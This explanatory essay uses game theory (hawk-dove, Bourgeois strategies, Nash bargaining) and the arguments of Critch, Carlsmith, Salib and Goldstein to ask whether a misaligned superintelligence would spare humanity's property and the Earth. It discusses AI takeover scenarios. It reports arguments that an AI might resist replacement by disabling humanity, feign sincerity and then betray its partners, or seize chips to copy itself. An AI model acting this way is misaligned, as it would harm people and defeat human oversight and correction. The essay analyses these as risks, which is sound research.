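# Could respect for boundaries emerge among agents whose values differ greatly?

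## The claim and the game of hawks and doves

A boundary is the limit of what an agent controls: its body, its territory or its resources. Other agents respect a boundary when they do not cross it without consent. *Acausal normalcy* (Critch, 2023) gives the examples of a cell membrane, a person's skin, the fence around a family's yard, a firewall and a national border. People who study the risks of advanced AI care about boundaries because developers may one day build a powerful misaligned agent, an AI system whose goals differ from those its makers intended. Such a system might be able to take whatever it wanted from humanity. Some writers hope that it would leave humanity alone anyway, because very different agents can settle on a rule of respecting what others hold.

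An AI might respect others' boundaries without liking anyone. Critch, an AI researcher, argues in *Schelling Goodness, and Shared Morality as a Goal* (2026) that any being with plans needs some of its resources to stay where it put them, so almost any civilisation could work out a norm against stealing. He expects the norm to be widely recognised but is much less sure that humans or AI systems will obey it. Guive Assadi, who wants the law to let AI systems own property, goes further in *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights* (2026), an interview on AXRP, a podcast about AI risk. He expects AI systems to keep human property secure even if humans do no work, because seizing it might damage capital markets in general.

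Enthusiasts for rapid AI progress often make the simpler argument that a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, would have no use for the Earth because the solar system is so large. Eliezer Yudkowsky (2024) argues against this in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, and his objections help show what a norm would have to add. But people use "leaving humanity alone" to describe vastly different outcomes, which need to be distinguished first.

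### Three things the claim could mean

At the least, respect for boundaries could mean that AI systems do not kill people. Ryan Greenblatt, in Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025), estimates that keeping humans physically alive would probably slow an AI's industrial expansion by less than a month, and very likely by less than a year. He estimates that such a delay would lose the AI systems well under a billionth of the resources they would eventually reach. But people could survive and still lose nearly everything else. Greenblatt notes that an AI with only a slight wish to keep humans alive might still boil the oceans and keep the survivors in a shelter.

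It could also mean leaving people the Earth, with its living things and its sunlight. Yudkowsky calculates that a superintelligence that had surrounded the Sun with energy collectors would lose about 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of the Sun's output, or one part in 2.2 billion, by leaving a gap wide enough to light the Earth. Greenblatt similarly estimates that preserving the Earth would take more resources than keeping people alive on it or off it, but still probably less than a billionth of the total.

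Or it could mean that people get a share of everything else, the other planets and the stars beyond them. The reassuring arithmetic does not apply here, because AI systems that gave people a tenth of everything would give up a tenth of everything. Greenblatt separates this question from whether people would die. Humans could survive a takeover and still have no say over how the AI systems use the resources of space. A norm of respecting what others already hold would not help much, because nobody holds the stars yet, and under a first-come rule they would go to whoever got there first. Assadi's version comes nearest to promising a share, since people who own capital in a growing economy own more as it grows.

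So even if people would survive, they might not keep the planet. Nor would a superintelligence spare them just because doing so took a tiny share of its resources. Yudkowsky compares it to Bernard Arnault, who has $170 billion but won't send a stranger $77 unless he wants to, however small the sum is next to his fortune. Greenblatt agrees that an AI with no motive to spare people would let them die, though he thinks a very small motive could be enough. Believers in norms propose a different motive. They argue that the AI would hold back because taking things from their holders leads to conflict, and it would lose more in the conflict than the things are worth. Whether that is true depends on the value of the prize and the harm done by fighting, a comparison biologists worked out for animals half a century ago.

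### Hawks and doves

In 1973 the biologist John Maynard Smith and his colleague George Price argued that game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose, could explain how animals fight. The mathematicians who invented game theory had people in mind and assumed that players reason. Maynard Smith (1989) later wrote in *Do Animals Respect Ownership?* that natural selection replaced reason in their theory, because animals that handle contests well leave more offspring and their way of handling contests spreads.

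The hawk-dove game is the simplest model of this sort. Two agents want the same thing, and each can play hawk or dove. A hawk fights until it wins or gets hurt. A dove makes a show of wanting it but gives way as soon as the other attacks. Let V be the value of the thing and C the cost of losing a fight over it, and suppose the agents are equally strong.

When a hawk meets a dove, the hawk takes the whole prize, V, and the dove gains and loses nothing. Two doves settle without fighting, and each gets the prize half the time, for an average of V/2. Two hawks fight, and each is equally likely to gain V or lose C, for an average of (V − C)/2.

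| Payoff to | against a hawk | against a dove |
|---|---|---|
| a hawk | (V − C)/2 | V |
| a dove | 0 | V/2 |

Alan Grafen (1987), in *The logic of divisively asymmetric contests*, gives these as the standard payoffs and defines C as how much worse off an animal is if it fights and loses than if it walks away. C is therefore large for an animal with good prospects elsewhere and very small for one with none, however severe the injury.

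If V = 4 and C = 10, everyone in an all-dove population averages 2. A single hawk among them gets 4 every time, so hawks multiply. They do not take over, because two hawks who meet average −3 and a dove who runs from a hawk gets 0. The population settles where hawks and doves do equally well. If p is the share of hawks, a hawk averages p(V − C)/2 + (1 − p)V and a dove averages (1 − p)V/2, and the two are equal when p = V/C. With these numbers, 40% play hawk, 16% of meetings end in a real fight, and the average payoff is 1.2, less than the 2 that everyone would average in the unstable all-dove population.

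Now let V = 10 and C = 4. Two hawks average 3, and a dove facing a hawk still gets 0, so fighting is the better choice whatever the other side does. The whole population fights and averages 3, while a population of doves would have averaged 5.

Maynard Smith and Price needed a term for a resting point of this kind, and theirs has stuck. An evolutionarily stable strategy is a way of behaving that, once common, no rare alternative can displace. Maynard Smith and Geoffrey Parker (1976), in *The Logic of Asymmetric Contests*, state the test exactly. Write E(I, J) for the payoff to an agent that follows strategy I when its opponent follows J. Then I is evolutionarily stable if, for every alternative J, one of two things is true:

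- E(I, I) > E(J, I), so that the newcomer does worse than the natives against a native opponent; or
- E(I, I) = E(J, I) and E(I, J) > E(J, J), so that the newcomer does equally well against natives but worse when it meets its own kind.

The comparison against natives comes first because a rare newcomer meets hardly anyone else.

A strategy is stable only against the alternatives the modeller included, as Maynard Smith and Parker point out. This limit matters whenever someone applies the test to new kinds of agent. In their example, Maynard Smith and Price had studied a larger set of strategies and concluded that the stable one was to retaliate, meaning to fight only if attacked. Gale and Eaves then found that the same set allowed another stable outcome, a mixture of hawks and "bullies" who attack but run if the opponent fights back.

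### Owners and intruders

The two contestants have been interchangeable so far, but in most real contests they differ, and the most common difference is that one of them arrived first. Maynard Smith and Parker asked what happens when both sides can see this difference and act on it.

Maynard Smith and Parker deliberately chose the hardest case, an uncorrelated asymmetry, which is a visible difference between two contestants that is unrelated to their fighting ability or to how much each values what they are contesting. They concede that they know of no perfect example in nature, because being the owner nearly always brings some small advantage. They wanted to know whether a difference with no such advantage could settle a contest. If it could, nobody would need to find a hidden advantage to explain why contests end without a fight.

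When the game includes roles, an agent can act one way as owner and another as intruder. Maynard Smith (1982), in *Asymmetric games*, defines the rule that has attracted the most attention, "If owner, Hawk; if intruder, Dove," and names it the Bourgeois strategy. An agent following it defends what it has and gives way to other owners.

Suppose that everyone follows this rule and that each agent is the owner in half of its contests. When two Bourgeois players meet, the intruder retreats, so nobody fights. Each player gets V as owner and 0 as intruder, which averages V/2.

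Now put one hawk among them. As owner it also gets V, because the Bourgeois intruder retreats. As intruder it attacks an owner who fights back, and it averages (V − C)/2. Over both roles its payoff is

½ × V + ½ × (V − C)/2 = 3V/4 − C/4.

Hawks cannot invade a population that follows the Bourgeois rule if V/2 > 3V/4 − C/4, which simplifies to C > V. Respect for ownership therefore holds only if the harm from losing a fight, C, is greater than the value of the contested resource, V.

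Hawks and Bourgeois players behave identically as owners, so they differ only as intruders, when they face an owner who is certain to fight. Retreating yields 0 and attacking yields (V − C)/2, so attacking is better when V exceeds C. At V = C, a hawk does as well as everyone else and nothing drives it out, so the Bourgeois rule is not stable there either, as the University of Helsinki lecture notes *Evolution and the Theory of Games* (2011) confirm.

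Two other newcomers always do worse than the natives in a population of Bourgeois players. A dove averages V/4, since it never wins as intruder and wins only half the time as owner. An agent that follows the reverse of the Bourgeois rule averages V/2 − C/4. Here are the payoffs for all four, using the two pairs of numbers above.

| One agent in a Bourgeois population | Average payoff | V = 4, C = 10 | V = 10, C = 4 |
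|---|---|---|---|
| Bourgeois | V/2 | 2 | 5 |
| Hawk | 3V/4 − C/4 | 0.5 | 6.5 |
| Dove | V/4 | 1 | 2.5 |
| Reverse rule | V/2 − C/4 | −0.5 | 4 |

When the prize is small and fights do serious harm, Bourgeois players earn 2 against each other, more than any other strategy would earn against them and well above the 1.2 that hawks and doves averaged without roles. A population of doves would also earn 2, but unlike the Bourgeois population it could not last. When the prize is large and fights do little harm, a hawk among Bourgeois players earns 6.5 to their 5, and respect for ownership breaks down. A teaching page by Kenneth Prestwich at the College of the Holy Cross (2000) uses a prize of 50 and a loss of 100 for injury. A Bourgeois player among its own kind then earns 25 and a lone hawk earns 12.5, as the formulas predict.

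The Bourgeois rule is stable only if fights would do enough damage, yet members of a stable population normally never fight. Parker and Daniel Rubenstein (1981), in *Role assessment, reserve strategy, and acquisition of information in asymmetric animal conflicts*, use the term "reserve strategy" for what an animal does when it does fight. An observer who sees owners living undisturbed cannot tell from this alone whether C is far above V or only just above it. C could therefore fall below V without any skirmishes beforehand.

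### The reverse rule

The derivation did not depend on the owner being the one who fights. Suppose everyone follows the anti-Bourgeois strategy: give way if you are the owner, fight if you are the intruder. When two such agents meet, the owner hands the thing over, so each gets 0 as owner and V as intruder. This again averages V/2, with no fighting. A lone hawk gets V as intruder and (V − C)/2 as owner, because it refuses to leave and the intruder attacks. Its average is again 3V/4 − C/4, so the condition is still C > V. Hanna Kokko, Andrés López-Sepulcre and Lesley Morrell (2006) state in *From Hawks and Doves to Self-Consistent Games of Territorial Behavior* that anti-Bourgeois is stable exactly when Bourgeois is. Biologists often call anti-Bourgeois the paradoxical strategy. It is rare in nature, for reasons they still dispute, but the basic game does not rule it out.

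"Owner" and "intruder" are only labels in this game. Kokko and her co-authors point out that any other difference both sides can easily see would work equally well. For example, whoever faces the sun could give way. The Bourgeois rule is therefore a convention, like driving on the left. Each agent follows it because it expects the others to, and another rule could have served instead.

Conventions work badly when the agents who meet follow different ones. With V = 4 and C = 10, a Bourgeois player averages −0.5 against an anti-Bourgeois player, compared with 2 against its own kind, because half the time both fight and the other half both hold back. In a population split between the two rules, the one with more than half of the followers has the higher average payoff and eventually takes over, so the starting mix can decide which rule the population ends up with.

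This is a serious gap in the claim about AI. The inequality C > V shows that some peaceful rule can last among agents who stand to lose more from a fight than they could win. People hold the Earth now, but a stable convention among powerful agents would protect them only if it favoured present holders and counted people as holders, and the inequality does not guarantee either condition.

### Why the result needs no shared values

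The model is attractive to anyone worried about AI systems with strange goals because it assumes little about the agents. They don't need to like each other or agree about what is good, as long as each wants the resource and fears a fight over it.

Suppose that one agent wants a valley for farming and another wants the iron under it. The intruder compares its own V with its own C, measured in whatever it cares about, such as children, money or tonnes of steel. If its C is larger, it does best to stay out of a valley that the owner will defend. If the intruder will retreat, the owner gets the whole valley by standing firm but only half of it on average by wavering, so it does best to stand firm. Neither agent has to weigh farming against iron. This applies even to a "paperclip maximiser", the standard example of an AI that wants only to make as many paperclips as possible. Assadi writes in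 *The case for AI property rights* that such an AI could work, invest and spend its money on paperclips.

It also matters little whether the agents follow the rule because they evolved to, as Maynard Smith and Parker had in mind, or because they reasoned their way to it. When C exceeds V, each side's part in the Bourgeois rule is its single best reply to the other's, which game theorists call a strict Nash equilibrium. An agent that reasons through the game and expects the other side to follow the rule therefore does best by following it too.

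Both requirements still matter. An agent that did not mind damage to itself, or that could easily replace its losses, would have a C close to zero and would fight over even the smallest prize. Differences in values do not undermine the convention as long as C remains greater than V for every agent that might intrude.

### What the result assumes

The model does need several things to be true of the contestants and their meetings.

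- Equal fighting ability. The payoff (V − C)/2 comes from giving each side an even chance of winning. A much stronger intruder would win most fights and rarely pay C, so it could profit from attack even where C is larger than V.
- Recognisable ownership. Maynard Smith's 1982 version has both contestants know for certain which role they occupy. If each believes itself the owner, both follow the Bourgeois rule faithfully and both fight. Ownership of a body or an occupied house is hard to mistake. A claim on sunlight, or on a company run entirely by software, might be less clear to an agent that did not grow up with human law.
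- Changing roles. Maynard Smith and Parker assume that any individual may find itself an owner on some occasions and an intruder on others. In the bare game an agent that only ever intruded would face the same test, C > V. Grafen's objection is that its C would not stay the same: if respecting the rule means always losing, there is little future left to risk in a fight.
- Fixed stakes. V and C are constants in the model, whatever the rest of the population does. Kokko and her colleagues regard this as inconsistent, since a territory is worth less where challengers keep arriving and more where nobody challenges the owner.
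- Isolated contests between two parties. The contestants have no history with each other and, as Maynard Smith and Parker say, their analysis leaves out what an animal has learned from earlier encounters with the same opponent. Nobody else steps in to help the owner or punish the intruder.

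## The case that respect for boundaries is a norm most intelligent agents would reach

The hawk-dove game allows more than one peaceful rule and does not determine which one a population will settle on. Andrew Critch thinks agents who reasoned about the choice would favour respect for boundaries, because any of them could notice that boundaries exist in the world. If he is right, agents that had never met and wanted quite different things could still arrive at the same rule.

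### Why bargaining needs boundaries

Critch (2022), in *«Boundaries», Part 1*, describes a boundary as a kind of membrane, a layer that physically or cognitively separates a living system from its surroundings. He means something more objective than a social custom, though some of his examples are intangible, such as the separation between two social groups that have stopped dealing with each other, or the line a person draws between romance and work.

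He argues that bargaining theory needs this concept. When agents meet repeatedly, a huge range of outcomes can be equilibria, meaning that no agent gains by changing its behaviour alone. Game theorists call the results that show this "folk theorems", and the theorems leave little to predict. Bargaining theory narrows the range by adding principles for choosing among outcomes. The best-known solution, by the mathematician John Nash, picks the deal that maximises

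(u₁ − d₁)(u₂ − d₂),

where u₁ and u₂ are what the two sides get from the deal, and d₁ and d₂ are what they would get if the talks failed. The pair (d₁, d₂) is called the disagreement point.

Suppose two agents are dividing 100 units and value every unit equally. If neither would get anything without a deal, Nash's formula gives them 50 each. If the first could walk away with 40 and the second with nothing, it gives the first 70 and the second 30. The split therefore depends heavily on what each side gets if talks fail, which is called the disagreement point. Critch points out that Nash recognised in 1953 that this point is not fixed. One side may make threats during the talks, and the other may respond by going to the police. Critch thinks people have a stable disagreement point largely because they can go home and be left alone there.

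Critch lists three things that might keep this fallback safe. The boundary might be physically strong, or there might already be a custom of respecting it. Failing both, it might be a boundary the agents would have agreed to respect behind a veil of ignorance, before they knew who would be strong and who weak. Against an AI that could break through any human defence and had no attachment to human customs, people would have only this hypothetical agreement. That is weak protection, because an agent that already knows it is stronger has no obvious reason to honour a deal it would have made in ignorance.

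Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, objected that other fields had understood boundaries for years, for example in the work of the neuroscientist Karl Friston. Critch agreed and said his complaint was about economics and game theory. Another commenter, Vladimir Nesov, suggested that when a bargain fails, the parties escalate and then bargain again within tighter, less comfortable boundaries. If so, people might always keep some boundary and still lose most of what they now hold.

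By 2023 Critch had extended the idea to civilisations that can never meet or communicate. He argued that they could still reach shared norms by reasoning about one another, and he called these norms acausal because the civilisations have no physical effect on each other. He expected norms of consent to be among them. "Ask before you enter my home" is a better candidate for a shared norm than a rule about following each season's fashions. On a cosmic scale, the same norm would require aliens to get our consent before visiting Earth.

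This might seem circular, since each civilisation supports the norm only because others would support it by the same reasoning. Critch answers with a result in logic called Payor's lemma. Let x mean "everyone supports the norm" and let □x mean "x can be proved". The lemma states that if □(□x → x) → x is provable, so is x. In words, suppose the agents will support the norm once they can prove that a proof of support would be followed by support. Then they will support it. The proof is short:

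- If x is true, then "□x → x" is true as well, so any proof of x can be turned into a proof of "□x → x".
- By the assumption, a proof of "□x → x" gives x. Putting these together, □x → x.
- That last statement has now been proved, so the assumption applies to it, and x follows.

The lemma deals with the circularity, but it assumes the agents already have a conditional willingness that logic can't give them. Critch himself strongly suspected that AI systems would not automatically discover and obey such norms.

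### Guessing what everyone else would guess

*Schelling Goodness, and Shared Morality as a Goal* gives the fullest version of the argument. It builds on the economist Thomas Schelling's idea of a focal point, an answer people choose because they expect others to choose it. Suppose you have agreed to meet someone in Paris tomorrow during the day, but neither of you has named a place or time. Critch guesses that you would try the Eiffel Tower at noon. You would be more confident in your choice if you both knew the city's phone networks were down, since each of you would know the other was guessing too.

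If ten strangers joined the game, you would probably be even more confident. The most popular answer is easier to predict in a large group, so more people think the trip is worth making, which makes the popular answer an even safer choice. Critch calls this the Schelling participation effect.

Critch then turns moral questions into games of this kind. For a question Q and a population P, the Schelling version S(P, Q) is the question of what P's most common answer would be if its members replied separately and all knew that everyone was trying to give the most common answer. In the "cosmic" version, P is the most general population he can describe, containing every plausible kind of intelligent civilisation. Its members share no history, so they must rely on facts that any successful civilisation would know. They may answer only "good" or "bad", and "bad" means only that the act counts against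 a plan, whatever else might be said for it.

His main example is stealing, which he defines broadly enough to cover cells and software. An agent steals if it crosses, without permission, the resource boundary of another agent capable of coordination, in a way that predictably upsets expectations about who controls what. The argument that the cosmic answer is "bad" has five steps.

1. It is easy to make a case for a norm against stealing, since anything with plans needs some stability. Even in a bacterium, the chemical pathways must not interfere with each other too much, and programs on a computer have to respect each other's memory.
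2. It is hard to make a case for the opposite norm. In a civilisation that openly praised theft, every part would have to spend heavily on guarding its supplies from every other part. Critch can think of exceptions, such as a civilisation whose members do no planning of their own, but he regards them as contrived.
3. Intelligent beings who thought about the question would notice that the first case is much simpler than the second.
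4. Each of them is trying to match the others and expects the others to notice this too, so a small lead for "bad" grows into a large one.
5. "Stealing is bad" is therefore the answer that most of them would give.

One could object that the conclusion is built into the definition, since hardly anyone would praise an act defined as taking without permission and upsetting everyone's plans. Critch largely accepts this. He wants the first two steps to be nearly trivial because other civilisations might fail to find a long argument.

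But Critch's definition of stealing leaves out stable predation and parasitism, because everyone then expects the losses. An AI that took a fixed share of human resources each year, on a schedule it had announced, might not be stealing in this sense.

The answer also depends on who is guessing. One commenter, a Parisian for most of their life, thought first of the square in front of Notre-Dame. When they asked Google's Gemini model, it answered with the Eiffel Tower in English and the square in French. Another commenter thought Critch had given too little weight to "singletons that have eaten their planet of origin". A singleton is a single agent in control of everything, and a misaligned superintelligence that seized the Earth would be one of the kind the commenter described. If the population is weighted by its members' resources, such agents might strongly influence the answer.

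Critch acknowledges that a simple argument could mislead. In his example, 20% of civilisations would say "bad" for one simple reason, 10% would say "good" for another simple reason, and the other 70% would say "good" for a reason too difficult for humans to follow. Humans might guess "bad" and be wrong. He suspects that no such hidden argument exists for stealing, but he doesn't claim to have ruled it out.

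### The same rule at every scale

A norm against stealing can apply to individuals, companies, countries and whole civilisations. Critch calls a norm scale-invariant if it stays useful at each of these levels, and his argument relies heavily on such norms. Groups that hold them tend to survive and combine into larger groups, so these groups make up more of the population whose answers count. The reasons for condemning burglary also apply to a civilisation that plunders its neighbour. Critch concludes that invasions are bad by the cosmic standard, though he expects they still happen.

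One apparent exception from human history is a society that forbids theft among its members but approves of robbing outsiders. Critch replies that such a society already accepts the rule but applies it only to a narrow group. It could still work out that larger groups would need the rule too.

One commenter on *Schelling Goodness, and Shared Morality as a Goal* thought this society would reject the question. It would distinguish two kinds of stealing and expect wide agreement that stealing from the in-group is bad and stealing from the out-group is good. Critch replied that groups also belong to a larger system, which can flourish through trade or perish through strife. He conceded that if the question were which group it is better to steal from, the answer might be the out-group. The commenter came to find scale invariance plausible, but pointed out that laws are harder to enforce at larger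 scales, so tribes and nations find it harder than individuals to escape a pattern of conflict.

Critch's answer is most convincing when the groups need each other, because a society that robs its trading partners soon has fewer of them. AI systems that traded only among themselves would have good reason to respect each other's boundaries, but that reason wouldn't apply to ours.

### Recognising a norm and following it

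Critch separates recognising a norm, endorsing it and adhering to it. Recognising a norm means only knowing that it is the answer people would converge on. He grew up near communities where everyone knew the expected answer was that premarital sex is bad, though most people were having it. He also describes an extreme case in which 1% of civilisations follow a norm and the other 99% follow neither it nor its opposite. The norm could still be the answer civilisations would converge on if its advantages were easy enough to work out.

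This distinction makes the argument much easier to believe. It also makes the argument much less reassuring, because a superintelligence could answer Critch's question correctly and still take the Earth.

Recognition could still help agents choose between the Bourgeois rule and its reverse. If Critch is right, they would all expect one another to choose respect for boundaries. Whether a particular agent then obeyed the rule would depend on its own V and C.

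Critch argues that an agent known to follow simple, widely accepted norms will find more partners and waste less on feuds with agents that would otherwise have cooperated. It might also meet other civilisations one day, or be living in a world that someone outside is watching, and its treatment of others could affect how those civilisations or observers treat it. The benefits of partnership give an AI among equals a strong reason to obey such norms. For an AI that needed nothing from people, the reason would have to be how these outsiders might treat it, and Critch argues only that this possibility deserves some weight.

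Another commenter, Oliver Habryka, suspected that the cosmic answer would undermine itself, because civilisations asked whether to follow it or their own sense of morality would converge on following their own. Critch replied that it was reasonable to act on one's own morality, all things considered, but that the cosmic answer was one of the things to consider. That is sensible advice for a person with ordinary human morals, but a paperclip maximiser could follow it and still decide to make paperclips.

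Jonas Hallgren's *Respect for Boundaries as non-arbirtrary coordination norms* tries to explain why agents would be motivated to respect boundaries. He starts from the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by cheating in any single round but both do better over time if they cooperate. His example is "angle shooting" in poker, where a player uses a deceptive move to get information, such as pretending to match a bet without putting in the full amount. If the other players tolerate this, honest players leave for a table where it isn't tolerated. Tables where players respect boundaries therefore attract more players, and Hallgren expects such environments to outcompete others. He adds an argument from active inference, a theory that organisms act to keep their surroundings predictable. Boundary violations make the future harder to predict, so agents do better where violations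 are rare.

The poker argument depends on players being able to move to another table. People can't leave the Earth to get away from an AI that takes their land, and the AI might be no worse off if they did. Hallgren also asserts the link to the prisoner's dilemma without working out a model. He would have to specify what a cheat gains, what it loses when others leave and how much it cares about later rounds. Depending on those numbers, cheating could turn out better or worse than cooperating. The argument from prediction is also incomplete, because an agent that plans a violation need not be surprised by it, even if the victim is.

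### Coding agents and grass

Wei Dai, who writes about AI and decision theory, challenged the idea that stealing is a natural question for every civilisation. When he uses AI agents to write software, he constantly shuts them down and takes back the resources he gave them, and those agents do the same to agents of their own. He asked Critch to imagine a civilisation in which countless agents serve one central superintelligence in this way, and which grew through conquest or mergers under threat of conquest. That civilisation might consider stealing good because asking permission wastes time, or it might never think about stealing at all. On this view, theft is a moral issue for humans because we can't make others share our goals and can't create loyal agents to make full use of whatever we seize.

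Critch asked in response how often Dai intervenes. If Dai steps in after most of the tokens, or fragments of text, that an agent produces, it makes more sense to treat Dai and the agent as one larger agent, with no boundary between them to violate. Dai said this missed his main point, that norms may depend heavily on circumstances. Critch replied that he had started from the mathematics of boundaries, not from a human moral concern, and had then looked for an English word for taking things out of boundaries. He also pointed out that the shared wish to converge is part of the thought experiment, so his argument doesn't assume that real civilisations have it.

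Other commenters doubted that the coding agents were victims of theft. One noted that shutting down an agent destroys little, since the underlying model survives and can start another. A second argued that the agents have no recognised claim to resources, so taking resources back violates nobody's expectations. This may be a fair description of coding agents, but if agents without recognised boundaries have nothing that others can steal, people are safe only as long as powerful AI systems keep recognising human boundaries.

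The commenter who made this argument also questioned whether it holds across large differences in power. Norms of coordination make obvious sense between agents whose power is within a few orders of magnitude, especially if they can communicate or change their strategies in response to each other, but the commenter found it hard to see why such norms would protect grass. Critch agreed that they protect grass much less than they protect humans, but warned against rounding a small value down to zero. The commenter found this reasonably compelling.

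Even a very weak norm could be enough to protect the Earth if a superintelligence gave it some weight, because the AI would give up very little by sparing the Earth. Still, a little weight might not be enough, since people who grant that grass has some value mow it anyway. Critch speculates that beings would also want protection for the powerless in case they became powerless themselves, though he is less confident of this than of the norm against stealing.

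### Caring about others and keeping out of their way

An AI might respect boundaries because it valued doing so for its own sake. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith discusses two attitudes of this kind in *Being nicer than Clippy* (2024). Niceness, as he uses the word, involves giving others' preferences some weight for their own sake. Respect for boundaries means leaving others to manage what is theirs even if you could put it to better use. He imagines a sect of kind, law-abiding people whose main ambition is to fill their own homes and warehouses with paperclips. Their neighbours can leave them alone without caring about paperclips or helping to make any.

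Carlsmith then supposes that the sect grows richer and more numerous by entirely legal means until it controls most of the future. Everyone else keeps a secure and generous private domain, and the galaxies become paperclips. He thinks this would be a catastrophic waste, but a very different wrong from killing people and taking their things.

He believes that humans have an ethic of this sort, but says he is not claiming that many other agents would converge on it. He notes that its practical benefits often come from letting agents with different values and roughly comparable power live together without fighting. He hopes that humans and AI systems will be close enough in power during some important stages of AI development for those benefits to matter.

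Raemon (2020), in *morality as coordination vs altruism*, warns against confusing two reasons an act can be bad: it ruins our ability to coordinate, or it goes against our empathy or principles. Robbing a trading partner is usually bad for both reasons, but harming someone powerless may be bad only for the second. Critch's argument is mainly about coordination.

AI systems that valued boundaries for their own sake might still lose out to others that didn't, as the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes pointed out in a comment on Carlsmith's essay. Suppose one agent cares only about the state of the distant future, while another cares about that and about following norms. The first can follow norms when a good reputation is useful and break them when it can get away with it. Other things being equal, the distant future will look more like what the first agent wanted.

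Byrnes adds that an AI might not need allies, since it could make copies of itself or seize other systems' chips and run copies there. Few humans can behave sincerely for years and then turn on their friends as soon as they would benefit, but an AI might manage it easily. He isn't sure how decisive any of this is, and he rejects the stronger view that only an agent indifferent to norms could become very powerful. Humans invent technology and follow norms, so he sees no reason why an AI couldn't do both.

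The advantage Byrnes describes would shrink if AI systems could inspect each other's code and spot the ones that were only pretending. But he doubted that one AI could prove to another that the code it had handed over was its own. Carl Shulman, another researcher on AI risk, suggested that the two could instead openly build a third AI designed to carry out their agreement, then transfer their resources to it in small alternating steps. This might work well for two AI systems with resources to pool, but it would do little for people unless the AI systems had some reason to include them in the agreement.

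Joel Leibo, a researcher at Google DeepMind, and his co-authors argued in 2025 that agents can live side by side without agreeing on values, but that they need conventions and sanctions for those who break them. This approach requires much less of AI systems than Carlsmith's ethic does, and it doesn't depend on every civilisation solving the same puzzle. An agent that cares only about outcomes will follow a convention if the penalties are heavy enough and it expects to be caught. But someone has to impose the penalties, and a sufficiently powerful AI may have little to fear unless other AI systems help impose them. Some writers hope that legal property rights would give AI systems a reason to help.

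## The case that a shared property system would protect people

Some writers think AI systems would spare human property because they would own things too, which is also why wealthy people oppose looting. The AI systems would only need to own enough, under the same laws as people, that damage to those laws would hurt them. They wouldn't have to like people or share their values. This hope depends partly on a theory about why countries go to war.

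### Why different values need not lead to war

Governments often want incompatible things, but James Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) argued that this isn't enough to explain why they fight. War is destructive and risky, so under very broad conditions there is some settlement that both sides would prefer to fighting.

Suppose people and AI systems both want the same 100 units of land. The AI systems have a 60% chance of winning a war for all of it, and each side would lose the equivalent of 10 units by fighting. On average, war would leave the AI systems with 60 − 10 = 50 units and people with 40 − 10 = 30. Any deal that gives the AI systems between 50 and 70 units is therefore better for both sides than war, whatever each of them wants the land for. Political scientists call this range of deals the bargaining range. It exists because war would destroy the equivalent of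 20 units that the two sides could have shared.

Rational agents can still fail to reach a deal. They may have private information about their own strength and a reason to lie about it, or they may be unable to make believable promises. Powell (2006) found that promises are especially fragile when power shifts quickly.

Matthew Barnett, who argues for giving AI systems legal freedoms, applies Fearon's reasoning to AI. He points out that people with different values mostly live together in peace, and that scholars of war and crime tend to blame bad incentives and failed bargaining for the exceptions. A paperclip maximiser of roughly human ability would risk being shut down if it stole, so it would probably get more paperclips by buying them. Barnett accepts that this would not restrain an AI that valued stealing for its own sake. He also expects that as people lose influence, AI systems will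 find it easier to harm them but will have less reason to.

But a deal can be better than war for both sides and still be terrible for one of them. Suppose AI systems and people are dividing 100 units, and the AI systems would win a war 99% of the time and lose only 1 unit in the fighting. They would then expect 98 units from a war and accept nothing less in a deal. People would expect to win 1 unit and lose 10 in the fighting, so they would do better to hand over everything than to fight. A deal would leave people with two units at most. They could keep much more only if seizing their property would hurt the AI systems in some other way.

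### Trade between people and AI systems

In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, law professor Peter Salib and philosopher Simon Goldstein argue that trade could provide that reason. They start from present law, under which an AI system is the property of the company that made it. If the AI's goals overlap with the company's by 40%, the company will want to replace it with one whose goals overlap by 80%. A capable AI could foresee this and resist. Because governments would side with the company, the AI would have a reason to disable humanity as a whole.

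In their model, each side either attacks or ignores the other. The AI systems' payoff comes first in each cell.

| | Humans attack | Humans ignore |
|---|---|---|
| AI systems attack | 1,000, 1,000 | 5,000, 0 |
| AI systems ignore | 0, 5,000 | 3,000, 3,000 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, so both attack and get 1,000 each when they could have had 3,000. The hawk-dove game has the same structure when V is larger than C.

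The model covers only some AI systems. In *Peter Salib on AI Rights for Human Safety*, a 2025 episode of AXRP, Salib agreed when pressed by Daniel Filan that the AI can't be so weak that people could switch it off, or so strong that it has nothing to fear from a war.

Salib and Goldstein first consider a law that only protects AI systems from deletion and similar harms. Owners could still make them work almost entirely for human ends. In one version of the model, the law raises an AI's payoff from obeying such an owner to 1,500, which is more than the 1,000 it would get by fighting. Humans get 3,500, and neither side wants to change course. But this result depends heavily on the exact payoffs. If attacking a peaceful opponent were worth 3,999 instead of 5,000, humans would have to give up at least 1,000 to keep the AI systems from attacking. That would leave humans with less than the 3,000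 they could get by ignoring the AI systems. Humans would also be tempted to repeal protections that burden them and bring them no benefit.

Salib and Goldstein propose letting AI systems make contracts, own property and sue people who harm them, because trade can make both humans and AIs richer. A court could enforce a small contract in which an AI invents a vaccine in exchange for computing time. It couldn't enforce a contract in which humans and AIs agree not to destroy each other, because the winner of the war would leave no court to enforce it. In their model, each exchange is worth 3 to each side, and the two sides can keep trading as long as neither attacks. After 1,667 exchanges, each has earned 5,001, slightly more than it could have gained by attacking a peaceful partner.

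Salib and Goldstein leave out discounting, the lower value an agent puts on later gains, and say that including it would generally just mean more exchanges. That is true only if trade is likely enough to continue. If each exchange had a one in a thousand chance of being the last, both sides could expect to earn only about 3,000 in total, however long they planned to go on. With these payoffs, trade beats attack only if the chance of its ending is below 0.06% per exchange. An AI that expected to outgrow its human partners might think the chance was higher than that.

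War also remains possible when trade is worth more. Suppose lasting trade is worth 6,000 to each side. An AI that expects people to trade should trade too, since it would get 6,000 rather than the 5,000 it would get by attacking. If it expects them to attack, it should attack, because it would get 1,000 instead of nothing. Its best move now depends on what people do, so the legal rights have turned a prisoner's dilemma into something closer to choosing a convention. The AI should trade only if it thinks people are more likely than not to trade.

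Some evidence suggests that trade has this effect among people. Salib and Goldstein cite research finding less religious violence today in Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims have a history of trading with each other. They also cite an experiment in which Israelis who were randomly given the chance to trade a portfolio of Israeli and Palestinian stocks became more likely to vote for peace. In both cases, though, each group had something the other could use.

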